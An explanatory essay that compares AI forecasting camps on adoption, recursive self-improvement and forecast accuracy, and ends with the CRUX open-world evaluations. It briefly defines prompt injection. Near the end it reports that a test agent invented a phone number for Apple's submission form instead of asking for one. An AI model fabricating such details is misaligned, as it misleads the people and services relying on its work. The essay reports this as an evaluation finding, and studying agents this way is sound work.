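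Suppose people have one fatal crash for every 100 million miles they drive. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take six years. Ten thousand cars would take about seven months, but regulators may not allow that many until they have seen the results from the first thousand. A system that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager would still face this wait, unless regulators accepted simulations or other evidence.

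In fields where errors are rare and deadly, the need for proof is therefore a stronger reason to expect delays than the need for learning. It is a weak reason in software or mathematics, where people can often check the result directly.

### Does practice transfer to messier work?

Web agents face milder versions of these problems, because a mistaken booking is expensive but not deadly. Narayanan recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected useful personal assistants almost immediately. Developers then found that agents were unreliable, costly and vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hijacks an agent by hiding instructions on a web page it reads.

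The models also misinterpreted their situation. Narayanan liked to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model and let it move first, so he always won. When he asked why he was so good, one model's answer suggested that he could read robot minds. In early 2025, o3-mini correctly identified that he was choosing moves to beat it but still misinterpreted the turn-taking. Those models are old now, and the game is only a toy example of a system that can handle the rules but misses the context.

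Kapoor and Narayanan have since written a paper with colleagues that proposes measuring an agent's reliability and accuracy separately, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy (described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

More recent agents can at least work for much longer. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that students often build simple operating systems, and that Google hadn't checked whether the agents copied existing code. Even so, they accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. This gives some support to Cotra's idea that better error correction could fix many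 problems together. The experiment is weaker evidence of transfer, because the models had probably seen similar operating systems in training.

Several results from 2026 suggest that transfer is still limited. In the shadow evaluations and in METR's November tests, models did much worse at work that requires judgement than at engineering. If skill at checkable tasks transferred easily to judgement, the difference would probably be smaller. But OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October. Better transfer could partly explain this, but so could direct practice on similar tasks.

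Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart because they don't know what the models trained on. Cotra raised this difficulty in 2025. Researchers had tried to avoid it by giving a model a phrasebook for a language missing from its training data, but she found the test unsatisfying because it didn't require real fluency.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that a shortage of data could also slow AI research itself, and with it recursive self-improvement. Nobody has shown that the bottleneck will last, or that transfer will remove it. Narayanan's claim that AI needs *some* real-world learning is very plausible, but we can't tell from the results so far whether it needs months or decades.

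### How fast are firms adopting AI?

The camps disagree about adoption over the same years because they count different things. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor focused on what people were using AI for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

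How often people use AI also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

Alexander replied that time is a poor measure of importance. If a government official used AI to set tariffs, as some people suspected in 2025, a single session would have been enough to do it. Institutions that refuse to buy AI may also have little control over its spread, because a doctor can open a chatbot without asking the hospital.

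Each side can find support in newer figures. The first row of this table uses Census Bureau data, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in *AI and Employment* (2026). The next two rows come from McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
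| US firms using AI | 18% | 22% (eight months later) |
| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling up AI agents | 27% | 40% (a year later) |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | 37% (a year later) |
| OpenAI's revenue run rate | $13 billion | over $40 billion (a year later) |

The share of US firms using AI will reach 50% in a little under five years if it keeps growing by half a percentage point a month, or in about three and a half years if it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. Either pace is fast compared with the adoption of electricity but very slow compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. A firm can also count as a user long before it has reorganised any work.

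The data on profits support Narayanan and Kapoor more strongly. Many more large firms were scaling up AI agents in 2026 than in 2025, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit did not grow. Profit gains could still come later, as productivity gains did with electricity.

Revenue is the best evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slow. OpenAI's sales tripled while the number of US firms using AI grew at an annual rate of roughly 35%. If those firms were typical of OpenAI's customers, average spending per firm would have more than doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor say that intensity of use matters more than sign-ups, and spending is a rough measure of intensity. But OpenAI also sells to consumers and to customers abroad, and heavy use by programmers could account for much of the growth.

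Firms may spend heavily on AI and gain little if it speeds up a part of the work that wasn't the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor find that earlier technology has often already made the easy parts of a workflow efficient, while regulation or another outside constraint slows the rest. In law, AI can help both sides of a dispute produce more, which leaves neither better off.

### More code, but not much more software

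Programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, so software should be one of the first places where its benefits appear. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. He et al. (2026) also found that coding activity rose far more than software releases.

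Amdahl's law shows how a large increase in coding speed can lead to only a small increase in releases. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have been about 36% of the work behind each release. Deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing problems could account for the rest. This calculation uses the highest figure for activity and assumes that the extra code was worth writing. If AI led programmers to write code that nobody needed, coding's true share could be larger.

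Narayanan thinks companies where AI writes nearly all the code are a good precedent for AI research. He recalls that a year earlier many people expected software output to explode once AI could do this. Many companies have since reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. The companies are also discovering problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. He expects a similar result as AI takes over more research tasks, because people will still have to do essential work that is hard to define as a task.

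The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. Flat downloads may mean that people have no time or desire for more apps, but a company that builds tools for its own researchers doesn't need to find new users. The small increase in releases is more relevant, since people also have to choose, check and combine the results of AI research. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling in the pace of model improvement, is much larger than a 30% increase in releases. The difference could be real, or it could come from comparing scores on well-specified tasks with counts of finished products.

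### Narayanan and Kapoor on recursive self-improvement

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that the speed limits won't last. Alexander expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement and eventually become capable enough to overcome obstacles that now look permanent. For example, a superintelligent system might persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard these obstacles as external to AI. In September 2025, they added that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and might be unusually bad at finding new approaches. Their original essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI agents that all use similar models might make this worse by producing similar ideas.

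They expected AI to do a gradually increasing share of AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agreed, but said that exponential growth is also gradual in this sense. How much changes in a year matters more to a regulator than whether the change is gradual.

Their more recent statements leave a larger exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. These positions are consistent if self-improvement could change what AI can do before it changes most jobs. But they make self-improvement more important to their argument than it was in 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor said it was not a crux for them.

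After Anthropic published its chart of how much research Claude leads, Narayanan objected to people treating it as a sign of superintelligence. He wrote that delegating a task to AI doesn't mean AI has automated it, and that automating tasks doesn't necessarily produce faster progress or an intelligence explosion. METR's November estimate fills in one of these missing steps by measuring faster progress directly, but it doesn't show that the progress sustains itself.

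A few days before METR published, Anthropic said that it might be about to reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. It made the statement in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity. Some sceptics replied that spending on compute, which has grown even faster than capabilities, seems to be driving Anthropic's progress. That objection conflicts with METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration.

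Narayanan considers "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human in the loop, dangerous. He argues that people can oversee AI without approving every task, as long as they are involved at enough points in the process. A closed loop would remove those points, and he thinks regulating it would be better than limiting compute. The Hyperdimensional essay starts from a more optimistic position and reaches a similar conclusion. It opposes any handover of AI companies to AI but defends using AI in research under human control.

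### Which limits make catastrophe less likely?

Slow adoption by ordinary firms is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment or explosive economic growth. It is much weaker evidence against catastrophe, because the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. A bank taking five years to reorganise around AI would make little difference to them, though AI companies may have less money to spend.

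AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption. They know how to use their own models, face little regulation, and can use the newest version without going through a purchasing department. Governments are harder to judge. Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but the figure doesn't distinguish between making decisions and editing emails. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because so much of it is classified, so their essay doesn't address fears of a military race.

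Narayanan and Kapoor accept that misuse is another exception. They note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for optimism about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well societies prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view on jobs but not on safety. Thompson warns that if the argument for superintelligence is correct, AI that improves AI could quickly develop "terrifying capabilities". He thinks the government may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, because they expect adversaries, especially states, to match the most advanced AI within months,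 whatever restrictions a government imposes.

If they are right about those months, slow adoption could make misuse more dangerous, because attackers can use a new model immediately, while hospitals and power companies may need years to approve and install defences. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest heavily in those defences, but they also describe a federal government that struggles with normal policymaking. One of their examples of slow adoption is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

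## Whose forecasts have been more accurate?

Since 2022, people who expected fast AI progress have usually forecast benchmark scores more accurately than people who expected slow progress. Their record on AI's effects in the world is more mixed. In the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

### Scoring a forecast

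A common way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 0.36. Anyone can guarantee a score of 0.25 by always answering 50%.

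One question is not enough to show who forecasts better. If the true chance was 10%, the first forecaster was exactly right and had bad luck. Over many such events, her score would average 0.09 and the other forecaster's would average 0.34. The method therefore needs many reasonably independent questions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, who answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

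| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If we treat each figure as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

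That comparison is harsh because all four outcomes were cases of fast progress. A forecaster who gave every AI milestone a 95% chance would have scored very well on them. The same improvements in language models also probably explain most of the surprise in all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. One reason is that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Optimism about their own fields could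 explain both results, even if the experts had no special insight into AI.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These algorithms were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

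The participants disagreed much more about the end of the century. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%. Karger warns that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of such unlikely events.

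The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero, although the organisers had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. Sceptics of AI catastrophe therefore can't rely on the superforecasters' general reputation, nor can catastrophe forecasters rely on the experts' better results on AI benchmarks. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

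### The expert panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, so they put much less work into their answers than the tournament's participants did.

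The panel has also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them. Although the panel was wrong by five years, its forecast differed from the result by only a few problems. Forecasts also varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

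AI also nearly reached the median forecasts for METR's time horizons months early. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

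The same survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked when the figure would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, so superforecasters are no longer always the more cautious group. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings, so even at the slowest of METR's trends, one doubling every 196 days, AI would reach eight hours around August 2027. The median expert was in effect predicting a marked slowdown, but did not have to name the obstacle that would cause it.

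LEAP's forecasts for AGI are much later than the AI Futures Project's. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

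The condition makes these dates sound earlier than they are. If there is an 80% chance that it happens, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The experts' other figures imply that the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding, since one occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay it, but that doesn't easily explain a two-decade gap between forecasts. The AI Futures Project's "top-expert-dominating AI" has to beat the best experts, and the team thinks it could arrive before 2028. However, LEAP also requires a majority of its panel to agree that AGI exists.

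Questions about what a panel will think are easy to misread. In an early LEAP survey, respondents estimated what share of panelists would eventually pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. Someone can expect 20% of a panel to pick "rapid" without giving rapid progress a 20% chance. According to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of the results after readers pointed out the problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) adds that even the "slow" option described something close to AGI by 2030, so people who expected less had no good answer.

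### Benjamin Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. He thought the main exceptions were company leaders, who had slightly overestimated it.

Todd's own record is a useful case because he expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved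 one in September 2026, but the solution still needs formal confirmation. If it is confirmed, Todd's Brier score on that question will be 0.86.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also underestimated how fast benchmark scores grow. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% may be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

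The choice of forecasts somewhat favours his conclusion, though he did not simply pick examples that suited him. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the LEAP questions before anyone knew the answers, and he includes forecasts on which he did badly. But of his five formal forecasts, the two where the result fell outside his range were both about tests with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest. The results for time horizons, the share of work that people do with AI help, and revenue were within his range or on course to be.

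Scoring 2026 forecasts in October also catches a larger share of the underestimates than of the overestimates. A forecast is clearly too low as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high isn't wrong until its deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year, for example, may turn out too high, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss.

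He says that what company leaders predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. A delay of up to a year would be small in a forecast about 2050, but here it means that progress took up to three times as long as they predicted.

A different selection of forecasts can give the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks predictions about AI chosen for being the loudest. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true, the prediction of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, and the ledger counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss,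 whereas Todd treats it as slightly optimistic.

### A survey of people who fear catastrophe

A better test is to ask many people the same questions in advance. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, did this for 2025 with 421 forecasters. Most of them were probably catastrophe forecasters, since three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI better and cheaper than human workers at every task would lead to something like extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

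| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
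| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, which qualifies Todd's claim that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow. Some had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. But they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did.

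The survey also included yes-or-no questions about how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. The median forecast was a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised both, so the Brier scores were 0.16 and 0.49.

Epoch AI then compared people who expected such AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.39). This doesn't show that the two camps are equally accurate, because the survey had few forecasters as sceptical as Narayanan or Kapoor. Half of the respondents expected such AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the later group expected it in the 2030s.

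### Grading *AI 2027*

In February, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At 50%, events would take twice as long as in the scenario.

The overall figure is 58–66% when the predictions are grouped by topic, while averaging them one by one gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than measures of capability.

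Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue run rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew about as fast as in a typical run of the team's original model, but only 66% as fast as in the team's published curve, which contained an error.

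In July the team raised its estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. They had dropped some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, of which the one for SWE-bench had been quite inaccurate. Some of the increase may therefore come from the new list rather than faster progress. Their largest error was again about how much the public would care about AI. They also thought the scenario's account of mid-2026 was mostly wrong, because China had not merged its AI projects and the leading American companies were still not secure against their own agents.

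The scenario did much worse on the research speed-up, the quantity that matters most to an intelligence explosion. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, took the February grading to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what the team had predicted. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected but from a lower starting point. Lifland also objected there, writing that the pace was 17% *slower* than predicted. That would make it 83% of the predicted pace, but the calculation he described fits 17%.

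Here is an invented example of how both numbers could arise. Suppose the team thought AI was making research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.5 times by the following February, but later decided the true figures were 1.0 and 1.25. From the original starting point of 1.2, the speed-up rose by 0.05 instead of 0.3, or 17% of the predicted pace. From the corrected starting point of 1.0, it rose by 0.25, or 83%. The written grading includes Kokotajlo's explanation but not the number. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reason for the team's actual correction was METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down.

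The low score is still a fair criticism, because the team misjudged how much AI was helping at the time of writing. But the score may already be out of date. The scenario predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies about 1.8 times in October. The two figures measure slightly different things and METR's range is wide, but these estimates suggest that actual progress had nearly caught up with the scenario's least accurate prediction.

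Other forecasts of fast progress have also had mixed results. A forum scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, marks him wrong for expecting secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead. It also puts AI revenue well below his projection, although revenue that year beat most other people's forecasts. His prediction that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 was still unresolved.

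### The missing scorecard for sceptics

*AI 2027* has been graded item by item, but there is no obvious equivalent for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay or for the forecasts of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning. The comparison is therefore uneven so far. The AI Futures Project gave its critics dozens of dated claims to check, and people who make fewer such claims have fewer chances to be wrong.

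A rough check of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts is inconclusive. Figures on firms' profits support their forecasts, but figures on AI revenue count against them. Many forecasters with much shorter timelines also expected little effect on the economy by now, so getting this right doesn't favour either side. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". The clearest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts is whether developers build and deploy strong AGI within ten years, which won't be settled for a long time.

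At least one of Marcus's predictions looks bad. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. But one dismissal is too little to judge his record by, and judging him by his worst quotations would be as unfair as judging company leaders by their loudest predictions.

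Some forecasts are too vague to grade. Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", which sets no date by which he could be proved wrong. LEAP asked experts a checkable question about when three companies with at most five full-time employees will each have reported a value of at least $10 billion. The median answer was 2032. LEAP's threshold is much harder to meet than Altman's, so even a clear result won't show whether he was right.

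Forecasters who change their minds are also hard to score. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, as good forecasters should when the evidence changes. But someone who has published several dates can always point to the most accurate one. A fair score would count every forecast for as long as the forecaster held it.

### Accuracy about obstacles

Benchmark results are evidence against the forecast that limits on data or computing power would stop progress by 2026. They are weaker evidence about whether those obstacles will matter from 2027 onwards, when most of the warnings apply, and weaker still about adoption. Epoch AI notes that Erdil had later dates than Lifland largely because he thought benchmarks were a poor guide to real ability, rather than because he expected lower scores. The two could therefore have made the same benchmark forecasts,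 with equal accuracy, and still disagreed about the dates.

Questions about use are better tests of the adoption obstacle. Revenue grew faster than even the AI Digest's respondents expected. Most people in Todd's comparison expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Adoption was somewhat faster than forecast on these measures, but neither shows whether firms had reorganised their work or become more productive. On a LEAP question about power that hasn't resolved yet, the median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024.

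A forecaster can be right about most obstacles and still be badly wrong about dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when developers would have it, and her central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up well, including those about spending and the price of computing power. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%, according to a passage that a commenter quotes under LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold.

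According to the retrospective, Cotra's date was about twenty years too late. That estimate relies on current opinion about when AGI will arrive, because nobody has built it yet. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and she later finished third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. Her record is a reason to take her forecasts for the next year or two seriously, but it also shows that one wrong assumption can move a long-range forecast by decades.

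### Accuracy about catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to score. A forecaster who in 2023 gave a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would have been about 99% sure that none would happen by late 2026. A sceptic who gave a 0.1% chance by 2100 would have been almost 100% sure. The absence of a catastrophe so far was only about 1% more likely under the sceptic's forecast, so it is very weak evidence that the sceptic's forecast was more accurate.

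Forecasts of smaller harms can be checked more often, and catastrophe forecasters have been wrong about these harms in both directions. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in a 2021 scenario. The AI Digest's respondents expected more public alarm than there was, but OpenAI rated its models as a high risk for helping to make biological or chemical weapons sooner than they expected. That rating is about what a model could help someone do, and it doesn't measure how often anyone will try or whether safeguards will stop them.

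Forecasts about alignment are even harder to grade. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *AI 2027* grading observed that revenue and benchmark predictions can be graded precisely, while a claim that a model is aligned can't be shown to be false until something goes wrong. The forecasts that most divide the camps on catastrophe are therefore the ones with the least evidence of anyone's accuracy.

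## Could shared tests narrow the disagreement?

On average, a test brings two forecasters closer together only if they expect different results from it. In 2025 the camps mostly agreed about the near term, so few tests could have helped. The AI Futures Project's move to 2027 has created differences that people could test within about two years, though the results might not change anyone's forecast of catastrophe.

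### Why the camps must expect different results

Suppose A and B both give a test result the probability p. A's forecast of catastrophe will be a₁ if the result occurs and a₀ if it doesn't, and B's will be b₁ or b₀. Each forecaster's possible later forecasts average back to the present one, so the gap between A and B now is:

present gap = |p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀)|

The gap they should expect after the test is:

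expected gap = p|a₁ − b₁| + (1 − p)|a₀ − b₀|

The vertical bars mean we drop any minus sign. A positive and a negative term can partly cancel in the first formula but not in the second, so the expected gap is never smaller than the present one. If one result would bring A and B closer together, the other would push them apart by enough to make up for it on average.

Now suppose they expect different results. The numbers in this example are invented:

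| | Chance of the result | Catastrophe if it occurs | Catastrophe if it does not | Catastrophe, forecast now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Gap | | 20 points | 9 points | 21.2 points |

Someone who gives the result a 45% chance, halfway between A and B, expects a gap of (0.45 × 20) + (0.55 × 9), or 14.0 points. That is about a third smaller than the current gap. If A and B had both given the result a 45% chance from the start, A's forecast would be 19% and B's about 5%. Their gap would be 14.0 points both before the test and, on average, after it.

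We can also work out how much each forecaster contributes to the narrowing. The result would move A's forecast by 20 points (from 10% to 30%) and B's by 9 points (from 1% to 10%):

narrowing = (0.70 − 0.45) × 20 + (0.45 − 0.20) × 9 = 7.25 points

Each term multiplies how far a forecaster's expectation is from 45% by how much the result would change that forecaster's forecast of catastrophe. In a good test, therefore, the camps must expect different results and be ready to change their forecasts of catastrophe in response. Many tests of obstacles would not lead both camps to change their forecasts. Someone who gives catastrophe low odds because killing every human would be very difficult has little reason to change that forecast when AI research speeds up.

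This helps explain why earlier attempts achieved so little. One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found would have narrowed a typical pair's gap by about 5%, and the 2025 workshop found no near-term question on which the camps held strong opposing views.

The gap can also be measured as a ratio. A's forecast is now 8.6 times B's. If the result doesn't occur, the gap falls to 9 percentage points, but the ratio rises to 10.

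### CRUX and its first experiment

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is a project that tests AI agents on long, messy tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes its method and first experiment. The project began with 17 researchers from universities, government, non-profits and industry, including Narayanan, Steve Newman, Helen Toner of Georgetown University and Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute. The members have a range of expectations about AI, according to Kapoor and colleagues, but none of them helped write *AI 2027*.

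They call their tests "open-world evaluations" and give five loose criteria:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks, so researchers can study each closely.
- People may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- Researchers judge the result mainly by reading records of what the agent did.

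A test does not have to meet all five. For example, the group counts an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), even though the experiment ran in an isolated environment.

Benchmarks can understate AI's abilities as well as overstate them. An agent might fail an automated test because a CAPTCHA blocked it, even though it could have done the rest of the task. In an open-world evaluation, a researcher can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue.

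In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to publish a simple iPhone app in the App Store. The researchers wanted to test its handling of certificates, compliance forms, a privacy policy and Apple's review more than its coding. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

People had to intervene five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these, and the agent caused the other by losing track of login details it had already received. The researchers also found in the records that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The app's sound switch did nothing.

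The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went to building and submitting the app. Most of the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, without being told to look for one, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing because others could use the same method to flood the store with spam.

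### The limits of small tests judged by hand

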